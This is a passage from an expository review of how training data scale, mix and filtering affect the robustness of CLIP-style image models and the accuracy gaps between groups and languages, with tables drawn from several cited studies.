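If the million examples in the invented case were split evenly between A and B, A's error would be 6.4 percent and B's 9.4. That 3.0-point gap is smaller than the 3.2-point gap with a hundred times as much unbalanced data. More informative data could also lower B's floor. If better captions cut it from 8 percent to 6, the gap at a hundred million examples would fall from 3.2 points to 1.2.

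A developer who cares only about average accuracy may still have reason to rebalance the training data. Rolf and colleagues prove that when each group's data are equally useful for learning about that group, the mix with the lowest average error gives small groups a larger share of the data than they have of the population. In the example, if group B is a tenth of the population, it should supply about 19 percent of the data. The researchers also found in experiments that the make-up of the dataset affects accuracy more consistently than giving extra weight to scarce examples during training.

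Chen and colleagues, who otherwise lean towards the critics in their paper on catastrophic inheritance, report that the developers of the image models CLIP and MetaCLIP have already capped web-scale data at 20,000 image-text pairs for each of 500,000 visual concepts. Those models generalize better than ones trained on LAION's 400 million pairs. But a cap only removes examples of common concepts, and many concepts had fewer than 20,000 pairs before it was applied.

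Rebalancing also helps some groups more than others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0 to 100 percent. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not it was fine-tuned on any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when it was fine-tuned on none of them. They suggest that a group's share matters when the pretrained model already represents that group very differently from the rest. A group's rarity in the pretraining data did not reliably predict whether it would benefit.

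Post-training has also had uneven results. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) reports that larger open-weight models resist more attacks overall, but that their protection varies more between demographic groups. One of the smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B, combined strong protection with little variation, and the paper concludes that the disparity comes from how developers direct their safety training, not from mathematical necessity. This supports the reply in principle, but suggests that developers of larger models have not yet put it into practice.

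Fixes may also fail to carry over to new cases. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recall that automatic translations assigned a gender to Turkish pronouns, which have none, and that press coverage in 2018 led to a fix. In 2021 the same problem turned up in Hungarian.

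## Whether web-scale data make models robust to unfamiliar inputs

Many of the controlled experiments on this question involve CLIP, a model for images and text that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures than earlier image classifiers did. This could be because training on large and varied data helps a model handle unfamiliar inputs, or because very few kinds of pictures are unfamiliar to a model trained on 400 million images from the web.

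### How CLIP works and how well it did

CLIP contains two neural networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, and the other converts text into a list of the same length. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes the training task as predicting which of 32,768 captions came with a given image on the web. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of the others.

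Once trained, CLIP can sort pictures into categories the user chooses. To separate dogs from cats, a user supplies the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the phrase whose numerical representation is closer to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples for the task. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 learned from.

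Researchers test robustness on variants of ImageNet that keep its categories but change the pictures.

| Test | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by closely following the original procedure |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions |
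| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches |

People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy when tested on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI reports that CLIP narrows the accuracy gap between ordinary and shifted images by up to 75 percent.

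OpenAI's explanation is that models trained on ImageNet "cheat" by learning patterns that work only on that dataset, like a student who studies only past exam papers. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, so it could not learn those patterns. To test this, OpenAI used the examples to fit a classifier to CLIP's image features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 percent, but average accuracy on seven other datasets did not improve.

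This explains inflated scores on ImageNet itself, but not why CLIP recognizes a sketch of a dog. CLIP may have learned to do that from the many sketches on the web.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

A model that improves on ordinary photographs usually improves on unusual images too, so a higher score on sketches doesn't by itself show greater robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Model A gets 80 percent of ordinary images and 75 percent of unusual ones right, while model B gets 90 percent and 76 percent. B scores higher on the unusual images, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two sets, compared with 5 for A.

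Their solution is a measure called effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted images beyond what its accuracy on ordinary images predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. β is a curve fitted to many standard models that gives the expected shifted accuracy for a given ordinary accuracy. Suppose standard models with 80 percent on the ordinary test usually get 68 percent on the shifted one, and those with 90 percent usually get 80. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 68 = 7 points, and model B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

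Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 ImageNet models the year before CLIP appeared. Changing the network's design did little beyond raising ordinary accuracy. Techniques that protected models against artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, often didn't help with unmodified photographs from a new source. Only training on larger and more diverse datasets helped with several natural shifts, but the gains were small, and even a huge dataset didn't guarantee one. A model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while one trained on Google's 300 million images scored slightly below zero.

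Dataset size alone doesn't change effective robustness. If a developer trains on a random tenth of a dataset, accuracy falls on both tests, but the model stays on the same curve. Size still affects how many mistakes a user sees, because a model further up the curve gets more of the shifted images right. In this limited sense, the optimistic claim is true even for a dataset with no special variety.

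CLIP handled natural shifts far better than standard models did. However, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were generally no more robust than standard ones on the other tests in its benchmark.

### Tracing the advantage to the training images

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from captions, the phrases supplied at test time, and the training task of matching each image to its caption. The work on random subsets had already ruled out the number of images.

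To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr, the photo site that much of ImageNet came from. They then trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with category labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP.

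They also ran the opposite test, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that does make CLIP robust. They trained a network on the images alone, then taught it ImageNet's categories using the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one category. It scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 percent for a CLIP model trained with all the captions. The captions therefore added little robustness beyond making the images easy to collect and use.

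More than a hundred variations in the test phrases, some padded with random words, did not produce real gains in robustness either. Other matching tasks also produced no real gains when the images came from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that the mix of training images was the main cause of robustness.

They attributed the effect to diversity by elimination. Their own training runs compared ImageNet images with only one web collection, and they did not measure which aspect of the mix mattered. A later paper, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), reports that CLIP models pretrained on any of six web collections were robust to ImageNet shifts, while those pretrained on the captioned ImageNet photographs were not. The six collections range from about 12 million image-text pairs to about 2 billion, so even the smallest contains much of whatever the web supplies that ImageNet lacks.

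### Quality against quantity

Web collections also differ in how robust they make models. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources, using 5 million to 15 million image-text pairs from each: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, LAION, and a set of captioned images from unspecified web pages. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the highest effective robustness on sketches, and Reddit the highest on ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles and against odd backgrounds. Wikipedia, though carefully curated, did not always do better than barely filtered sources.

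Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on 7.5 million pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION. Its effective robustness fell between that of a model trained on Flickr alone and that of one trained on LAION alone, so combining the sources did not give it the strengths of both. Using all 30 million pairs from both sources gave the same result. When they varied the proportions, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

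This counts against the idea that every added source makes a model more robust. For any particular shift, the best single source would have made the model more robust than the mixture did. But a developer who can't predict which shift users will meet might prefer the mixture, because it avoids the worst result on each. A model trained on the doubled dataset could also be more accurate overall, a gain that effective robustness is designed to exclude.

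These experiments were small by web-scale standards, but much larger datasets show signs of the same pattern. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so most researchers use the LAION collection of about 400 million image-text pairs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) list scores for models of the same design trained on each dataset. On ImageNet, the model trained on OpenAI's data scores 63.4 percent and the LAION model 62.9 percent. The LAION model does better on sketches, by 49.4 to 42.3 percent, while the OpenAI model does better on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, by 31.4 to 21.6 percent. Since the amount of data and the ImageNet accuracy are nearly equal, the choice of images is a likely reason for these differences.

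### Removing near-copies of the test images

The mix of training images could make a model robust in two ways. Varied images might teach it general features, such as the shape of a dog, that also apply to images in a new style. Or the mix might include images in the test's style, or even the test images themselves.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found reason to suspect the latter. About 3.1 percent of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04 percent in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. It got 35 percent right when LAION contained nothing much like them, and up to 69 percent when it contained a copy.

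They then retrained CLIP on LAION after removing the images that were too similar to the test sketches. They measured similarity by using an existing CLIP model to convert each picture into numbers and comparing the numbers. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. The remaining LAION images were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's training images were.

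Removing the images that closely resembled the test images cut 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. The retrained model scored 68.3 percent on ImageNet, and an ImageNet-trained model with that score would be expected to reach about 14 percent on sketches. Its effective robustness, the gap between actual and expected accuracy, was therefore about 31 points, compared with about 36 before the removal. The removed images explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

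The researchers also found that a large part of LAION contributed little to performance on these tests. They discarded the images least similar to six ImageNet tests and trained CLIP on the remaining 100 million. It roughly matched a model trained on twice as many images. A developer can filter data this way only when the test is known in advance, but the result suggests that much of the data in a crawl doesn't make a model more robust on a given task.

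### Removing every drawing

The training data still had domain contamination after near-copies of the test sketches were removed, because millions of other drawings remained. A model tested on a sketch of a particular dog could still have learned from sketches of other dogs in other poses, and from sketches of cats and bicycles.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore tried to remove the whole domain. It divided images into photographs, which keep fine texture such as fur or wood grain, and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, whose texture is simplified or flat. A third category held ambiguous cases, including collages and images that were mostly text.

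There were too many images, 200 million, to sort by hand, so the researchers trained classifiers to do it. They first labelled 19,000 random LAION images, with a person confirming or correcting a rough automatic guess for each. They used 13,000 for training, 3,000 for tuning the classifiers and 3,000 for a final test. The best classifier for photographs was a CLIP model fine-tuned to choose among the three categories. For renditions they used another classifier, which estimates how probable an image is among renditions relative to other images.

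The researchers valued purity over keeping every usable image, so they set each classifier's threshold so that 98 percent of the images it accepted in the tuning set belonged to the right category. At that threshold, the photograph classifier accepted only 41 percent of the photographs in that set, and the researchers discarded the rest along with the drawings. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million drawings, paintings and similar images. They also cleaned the test sets, because several supposedly pure ones were mixed.

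In the final test, 95 percent of the images the filter accepted were photographs, so LAION-Natural may contain a few million images that are not. Any drawings among them would improve the model's performance on drawings, and the experiment would then understate how much CLIP depends on having drawings in its training data.

To measure that dependence, the researchers trained one CLIP model on LAION-Natural and another on an equally large random sample of LAION, which included drawings. They divided the first model's accuracy on a test by the second's and called the result relative corrected accuracy. A value of 1 means removing the drawings made no difference, and 0.5 means it halved the accuracy. Because the two samples were the same size, a drop can't come from having fewer images.

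The ratio was about 1 or slightly higher on tests made of photographs, and about 0.4 on most tests made of drawings and paintings. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests for models trained on 57 million images.

| Training images | Photographs | Drawings and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
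| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The middle row is strong evidence that the drawings themselves improved accuracy on renditions. Replacing fewer than a quarter of the photographs more than doubled that accuracy and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point.

The researchers ran their classifiers on the 187 million LAION images that remained after the 2023 experiment had removed near-copies of images in all six tests, and found that at least 6.4 percent were still renditions. The 2023 experiment therefore showed that CLIP doesn't depend on copies of the test pictures, but it could not show that CLIP copes with a style it has never seen.

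The model trained on LAION-Natural did keep some robustness on photographs. Its effective robustness matched that of ordinary LAION models on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Web photographs already include many odd angles and backgrounds, so this may not be true generalization to them. Nobody has removed such photographs from a training set in the same way, and doing so would be difficult because, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out in 2023, the pictures in ImageNet-A don't form a domain with clear boundaries.

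These models are also much smaller than the largest ones. The ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, and the researchers expect it to hold for larger sets. If it does, a developer could not make up for missing drawings by collecting more photographs. But when the researchers added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

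### Learning one style from others

Web crawls usually contain images in many styles, not only photographs, and a model might learn from this variety to recognize a dog however it is drawn. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by building training sets from photographs and five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles. They varied which styles and categories appeared, kept the sets comparable in size, and tested each model on the same categories of sketches.

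| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and every other style, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some categories that are also possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of unrelated categories instead | 36.9% |
| Every style, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

Adding images in other styles closed about 43 percent of the gap between a model trained almost only on photographs and one trained on the relevant sketches. Adding sketches of unrelated things as well raised that to 70 percent. This second result may explain why removing near-copies reduced performance so little in 2023, since a model trained on sketches of many things can often recognize a sketch of something else.

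Partial coverage can also mislead a model. Suppose a model must choose between cats, dogs and horses, and its training data include sketches of cats and horses but none of dogs. It may learn that a sketch must show a cat or a horse. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this shortcut explains why the model trained on sketches of only some of the answer categories did slightly worse than the model trained on no sketches.

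This failure was severe for doodles. One model got 50.7 percent of doodles right when it had trained on doodles of the same categories, but only 1.7 percent when it had trained on doodles of other categories. The parts of the network that were active for doodles also overlapped less with those active for the other styles. The model seems to have learned to recognize doodles separately, so its knowledge of dogs in paintings and photographs helped it little with doodles of dogs.

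Kempf and colleagues used training sets of only about half a million to 10 million images, so a much larger model might share more across styles. The claim that captions don't matter also needs qualifying, because CLIP models were consistently more accurate than ordinary classifiers trained on similar mixtures. Kempf and colleagues think the richer information in captions may explain the difference.

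### How often a concept must appear

A model may fail to recognize an object that was too rare in its training data, even when the image is in a familiar style. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five web datasets. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the picture, because captions often don't mention what is in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

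Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each equal gain took several times as many examples. For a hypothetical model that gets 40 percent of pictures right for concepts with 1,000 examples and gains 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase, it would take 10,000 examples to reach 50 percent, 100,000 to reach 60 percent and a million to reach 70 percent.

In this example, collecting ten times as many pages from the same web would add 10 points for every concept, so rare concepts would improve but stay just as far behind common ones. Most concepts are rare in all five datasets, and they are largely the same concepts in each, even though the developers gathered and filtered the data differently. A new crawl is therefore unlikely to fill the gaps left by an old one unless someone searches for what is missing.

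The relationship remained after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a set of 200 million. This suggests it isn't just a side effect of common concepts being more likely to have near-copies of test images in the training data. The relationship also appeared in a dataset made entirely of synthetic images and captions. But much of the evidence compares different concepts within the same model. A particular type of aircraft may be both rarer and harder to recognize than a dog, so adding pictures of that aircraft might help more or less than the line predicts.

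Models trained on public and private datasets all did markedly worse on "Let It Wag!", a collection of rare concepts assembled as a further test.

### Whether architecture can replace data

Developers can change a model's architecture as well as its data. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) replaced both of CLIP's networks with Mamba networks. A Transformer compares every part of an image directly with every other part, while a Mamba network scans along the image and keeps a running summary. The researchers expected scanning to make the model less likely to rely on misleading details.

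Shabtay and colleagues trained CLIMP on about 12 million image-caption pairs. Two versions scored 49.8 and 48.1 percent on the ImageNet-O test, while a standard CLIP model trained on 2 billion pairs, 167 times as many, scored 42.3 percent. They conclude that architecture can outweigh the amount of data.

It did on that test, but other scores make it unlikely that this holds in general. The version that scored 49.8 percent on ImageNet-O got 27.0 percent on ImageNet-Sketch and 46.6 percent on ImageNet-R. The CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION pairs got 49.4 and 73.5 percent on the same two tests, according to scores Mayilvahanan and colleagues listed in 2023. CLIMP's image network had also trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs before it trained on the 12 million pairs.

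The comparison with Transformers trained on the same pairs is fairer. CLIMP averaged 34.8 or 35.2 percent across five shifted tests, depending on the version, and the best Transformer averaged 33.2 percent. The 34.8 percent version also beat that Transformer on ordinary ImageNet, by 43.5 to 40.7 percent, so its lead on shifted images could come from higher accuracy in general. Shabtay and colleagues did not report effective robustness, which would help separate gains in robustness from gains in general accuracy.

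### Whether coverage is enough for users

A defender of web-scale data can accept all these findings but argue that they don't matter in practice. Someone who wants a model to identify drawings doesn't care whether it generalized from photographs or trained on drawings, as long as it works. If the web contains nearly every kind of picture, a model trained on enough of it will seldom encounter an unfamiliar kind.

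This is a good reply for common subjects in common styles. The experiment with LAION-Natural supports it, since training on 13 million drawings restored most of the lost performance with almost no decline on photographs. The reply also explains why CLIP was so useful despite its weakness on styles missing from its training data.

Training on web-scale data doesn't make a model robust to kinds of images that the web lacks. OpenAI's CLIP could read other kinds of text in images, but it read only 88 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, a standard test on which people score 99.75 percent. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, attributes this to poor generalization to images outside the training data and calls it naive to assume that a large dataset will cover everything. Medical scans are a more serious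 case, and most are missing from the web because hospitals keep them private.

Web-scale training also fails to cover rare combinations. A crawl can contain millions of doodles and millions of pictures of some animal but almost no doodles of that animal. A list of the styles in the training data would not reveal this gap, and the number of possible combinations of object, style, angle and lighting grows much faster than any crawl. Kempf and colleagues' results suggest that a model will handle some unseen combinations fairly well and fail almost completely on others.

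Fine-tuning a model for a particular task can reduce the robustness it gained from broad training data. *Interpreting CLIP* reports that fine-tuning robust CLIP models on ImageNet made them less robust, although they kept a significant part of their advantage. A company that fine-tunes a general model on its own product photographs may therefore make it more accurate on those photographs but less accurate on customers' snapshots.

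Finally, users have to know whether the training data include images like theirs. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch is good evidence that a model can handle similar sketches, but much weaker evidence that it can handle thermal images from a factory, because training on sketches may explain the score. Without access to the training data, the factory's engineers would have to label some of their own images and test the model on those.

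## Whether accuracy gaps between groups and languages close as data grow

Web crawls cover people and languages as unevenly as they cover image styles. English accounts for about 35 percent of the pages behind Google's 100 billion image-text pairs, and Māori for about 0.001 percent. Training on more of this data reduces errors for most groups, but groups with higher error rates catch up only if their errors fall faster, and "faster" can mean two things.

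### Absolute and relative gaps

Suppose a speech recognizer mistranscribes 20 percent of words from one group of speakers and 10 percent from another. After training on more data, those error rates fall to 12 and 5 percent. The difference between them (the absolute gap) has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 7, but their ratio (the relative gap) has grown from 2 to 2.4.

The absolute gap is the number of extra mistakes per hundred words for the worse-served group, so it matters most when each mistake has consequences. Changes in the relative gap show which group's errors are falling faster proportionally. If both error rates halve, the absolute gap halves but the relative gap stays the same. A gap can also narrow because the better-served group gets worse, so it helps to look at the error rates themselves.

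### A hundredfold increase in images

Wang and colleagues compared their full set of 100 billion pairs with random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter by quality or language. They trained CLIP-like models in three sizes, the largest with about 600 million parameters. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so those trained on the smallest set went through it 100 times.

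Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made little difference on standard tests. The largest model's accuracy on ImageNet was 70.4 percent with 1 billion pairs, 74.4 percent with 10 billion and 75.1 percent with 100 billion. Its accuracy at finding the right caption for a photograph fell from 58.0 percent with 10 billion pairs to 57.5 percent with 100 billion. Across all the standard tests, the difference between these two data sizes was not statistically significant (p = 0.9).

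On tests of cultural diversity, however, the same step brought a clear gain (p = 0.002). In locating Dollar Street photographs, the middle-sized model improved from 35.9 to 41.7 percent and the largest from 40.9 to 46.3 percent. The gains were not smooth, since the middle-sized model had done slightly better with 1 billion pairs (36.4 percent) than with 10 billion.

On the Dollar Street pictures, however, the largest model's accuracy at naming household objects rose only from 50.0 to 52.6 percent with a hundred times as much data. A model may learn to tell where a photograph was taken without learning to recognize the objects in it.

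### Rare languages

Wang and colleagues tested how well models matched 3,600 photographs to captions that people had written in 36 languages. The largest model picked the right Telugu caption 3.6 percent of the time after training on 1 billion image-text pairs, 26.9 percent after 10 billion and 34.7 percent after 100 billion. The model learned almost no Telugu from 100 passes through the smallest set, which has about 360,000 Telugu pairs. The full set has about 36 million.

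Accuracy for Māori stayed at about 1 percent at every scale, even though the full set has about a million Māori pairs. A hundredfold increase in data can therefore improve accuracy for one rare language but not for a rarer one.

The table gives the largest model's average error in matching images and captions. The seven rare languages are Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Māori, Swahili and Telugu.

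| Training pairs | Error, rare languages | Error, common languages | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.6% | 53.4% | 33.2 points | 1.62 |
| 10 billion | 73.7% | 43.1% | 30.6 points | 1.71 |
| 100 billion | 70.9% | 41.8% | 29.1 points | 1.70 |

Over the whole range, the absolute gap shrank by 4 points while the relative gap grew. Wang and colleagues emphasize the last step, in which accuracy rose by 2.8 points for rare languages and 1.3 for common ones. The smallest model gained only 1.1 points on rare languages in that step, so larger models seem to benefit more from the extra examples.

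They also rebalanced the middle-sized model's training data by repeating pairs in the seven rare languages until each made up 1 percent of the examples. The table compares the model's average accuracy with and without this rebalancing.

| Training pairs | Rare languages: original mix | Rare languages: rebalanced | Common languages: original mix | Common languages: rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
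| 1 billion | 12.3% | 21.2% | 44.5% | 43.8% |
| 10 billion | 22.9% | 28.0% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| 100 billion | 25.0% | 29.9% | 54.6% | 54.3% |

A model trained on 10 billion image-caption pairs, rebalanced toward rare languages, did better on those languages than one trained on 100 billion pairs in the original mix. On common languages, it scored about 1 point lower than a model trained on the same 10 billion pairs without rebalancing. If rare languages are the main concern, rebalancing a crawl is better than making it ten times larger. Even so, repeating scarce data has limits. Raising Māori to 1 percent of the data meant showing the model each Māori pair roughly a thousand times as often, and accuracy at finding the right image for a Māori caption rose only from 0.4 to 3.8 percent.

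### Three measures of fairness

Wang and colleagues also measured representation bias, association bias and performance disparity in the same models. For the first, they gave the models random ImageNet pictures and the labels "male" and "female". The models chose "male" about 85 percent of the time, regardless of the amount of training data. For the largest model, the figures were 86.8, 85.0 and 86.6 percent.

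One test of association bias used photographs of faces and pairs of occupations, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager". The links between gender and occupation were no weaker after training on 100 billion image-text pairs than after training on 10 billion. This result fits the argument that a larger random sample reproduces the same skew.

The researchers report that the third measure, performance disparity, improved. They define it as the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups. The groups are household income brackets for Dollar Street and six regions of the world for GeoDE, another collection of photographs of objects. The table gives the disparity in percentage points.

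| Test | Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, by income | Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| | Middle | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| | Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| GeoDE, by region | Small | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| | Middle | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| | Large | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

On Dollar Street, only the small model's disparity clearly fell. The large model's disparity was almost unchanged, and its final accuracy was 66.1 percent for the richest homes and 34.1 percent for the poorest.

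On GeoDE, all three models had lower disparities at 100 billion than at 1 billion, but by less than a point and for different reasons. The small model became less accurate in every region, and its disparity fell because it lost more accuracy in Europe than in Africa. The middle-sized model improved in both, but its error rate for Africa rose from 1.66 to 1.75 times its rate for Europe. Only the large model improved in every region and reduced both the disparity and the ratio of error rates. The tables give no error margins, so some of these changes may be due to chance. These results only weakly support a general claim that more data reduces disparity, and the income gap is by far the larger problem.

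### What quality filters remove

To test the effect of filtering, Wang and colleagues made three sets of 5 billion image-text pairs. The first was a random sample of English pairs. For the second, they used OpenAI's CLIP to select English pairs whose image and text matched well. For the third, they trained their own classifier to select well-matched pairs. The table gives the middle-sized model's accuracy after 30 billion training examples.

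| Training set | ImageNet | Bird species | Landmarks | Dollar Street location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random English sample | 75.7% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 27.5% |
| Selected with CLIP | 76.1% | 78.1% | 53.6% | 17.2% |
| Selected with the classifier | 73.6% | 76.3% | 29.8% | 12.2% |

Filtering with CLIP improved accuracy on birds but lowered it by 10 points on locating homes. One likely reason for the drop is that CLIP gives low scores to scenes it doesn't recognize, so the filter discards the kinds of image most needed in training. A developer who tested only on ImageNet and birds would have concluded that the filter was an improvement.

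Selection also improved some results. The classifier's selection raised accuracy at naming objects in Dollar Street homes from 50.6 to 52.9 percent. CLIP's selection reduced representation bias. The model trained on it was 14 points from an even split between "male" and "female", compared with 31 points for the model trained on the random sample.

### Relative gaps in language models

Held and colleagues studied text, and increased model size along with the data. They trained 85 language models on each of three corpora: openly licensed text, filtered web pages, and web pages mixed with synthetic rewrites. For each amount of computation, they found the best balance between model size and data. They measured error by how badly a model predicts a text, and found that this reliably indicates how accurately it answers questions.

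Their ratio of errors is G(F) = γF^Δβ, where F is computation. The relative gap narrows as computation grows if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive. In the speech example, F is measured in multiples of the smallest budget, so γ is the starting ratio of 2. If the improvement to 12 and 5 percent took 100 times the computation, Δβ is about 0.04, because 100 to the power 0.04 is 1.2 and 2 × 1.2 is 2.4.

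The formula leaves out error floors, meaning the error that remains however much data is added. If each group has its own floor, the ratio between the groups' errors will eventually settle at the ratio of their floors, whatever the early trend.

Accuracy gaps between academic subjects narrowed on all three corpora, though at different speeds. The gap separating science and mathematics from the humanities fell from 21 to 12 percent on the filtered web pages and from 21 to 4 percent on the mixture with synthetic text. The test's humanities questions include law and philosophy, which Held and colleagues say are sparse in web crawls.

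Varieties of English did not converge in the same way. The researchers used the written part of the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from each country. The models' predictions improved for every variety. With each tenfold increase in computation, the relative gap with American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percent for Canadian English, but widened by 0.3 to 0.8 percent for Nigerian English and by 0.5 to 0.9 percent for Sri Lankan English. The gap for Singaporean English hardly changed. These changes are small, but the writers in the corpus all had at least a high school education, and everyday speech may differ more from what the models learned.

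English varieties with more speakers online when researchers compiled the corpus tended to gain more from scale, with a correlation of at least 0.82 across ten countries. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) measures coverage more directly, by counting how often the names of each region's large cities appear in a sample of the filtered web corpus. The more often a region's cities appeared, the more closely models' results for that region followed a scaling law. Both findings suggest that coverage affects who benefits from scale, but they rest on a handful of regions that differ in many other ways.

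Held and colleagues then tested the effects of data and model size separately. When they kept the model at 40 million parameters and added text, predictions improved for all varieties, but the relative gaps stayed almost the same. When they kept the amount of text fixed and enlarged the model, the gaps changed much as they had in the main experiment. So the changes in the relative gaps came from larger models rather than more data.

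This is the most direct evidence for text, but 40 million parameters is tiny. In the image experiments, the largest models gained the most from extra examples of rare languages, so tests on a model this small may miss an effect that would appear in a larger one. Even the largest models in the study were small. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the top compute budget of 10²⁰ operations would train a billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes almost 5,000 times as much compute.

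### How to divide the training data

A formula from Rolf and colleagues helps explain why rebalancing worked when volume did not. They model the error for group g as

error = σ²n_g⁻ᵖ + τ²n⁻ᑫ + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number from all groups. The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group's own data, such as the Telugu word for "bridge". The next covers what any group's data can teach, such as what a bridge looks like. δ is the group's error floor. A larger random crawl raises n_g and n in proportion. Rebalancing raises n_g while n stays the same, so it helps most when the first term is large.

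How much data from one group helped a model with another group varied widely in their experiments. In one, a model sorted pictures of animals and vehicles by whether they travel by air or land, and training on vehicles barely helped it sort animals. In another, a model predicted readers' ratings from their book reviews, and the total number of reviews mattered more than the number from a particular genre.

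The formula also supports giving small groups a larger share of the data than their share of the population. Average error is lowest when a group's share of the data is proportional to (γ_gσ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is its share of the population. The earlier figure of 19 percent for a tenth of the population assumes that p is 0.5 and σ² is the same for everyone. If σ² is twice as large for that group, meaning that its own data reduce its error more, the best share rises to about 27 percent.

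Rolf and colleagues tested whether a developer could find a good mix in advance. They took a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, fitted the curves, and chose the mix that should give the lowest error for the worse-served genre. New training sets with that mix did better than both an even split and the population's proportions, and average error did not rise. But the method was unstable. For a training set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82 percent, depending on which reviews were in the pilot sample.

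Across much of the range, changing the mix had little effect on average error but a large effect on each group's error. A developer who tracks only the average could therefore harm one group without noticing, or help it while barely changing the average. But collecting more data from a small group can mean more surveillance of people who have not consented.

### Languages in current models

Tests of commercial models can't isolate the effect of data, but they show whether gaps remain. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models in 30 languages. Each model translated English sentences into another language and back, and three other models judged how much of the meaning was preserved. Scores correlated strongly with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl (r = 0.86). That share ranges from 41 percent for English to 0.0001 percent for Fijian and Dzongkha.

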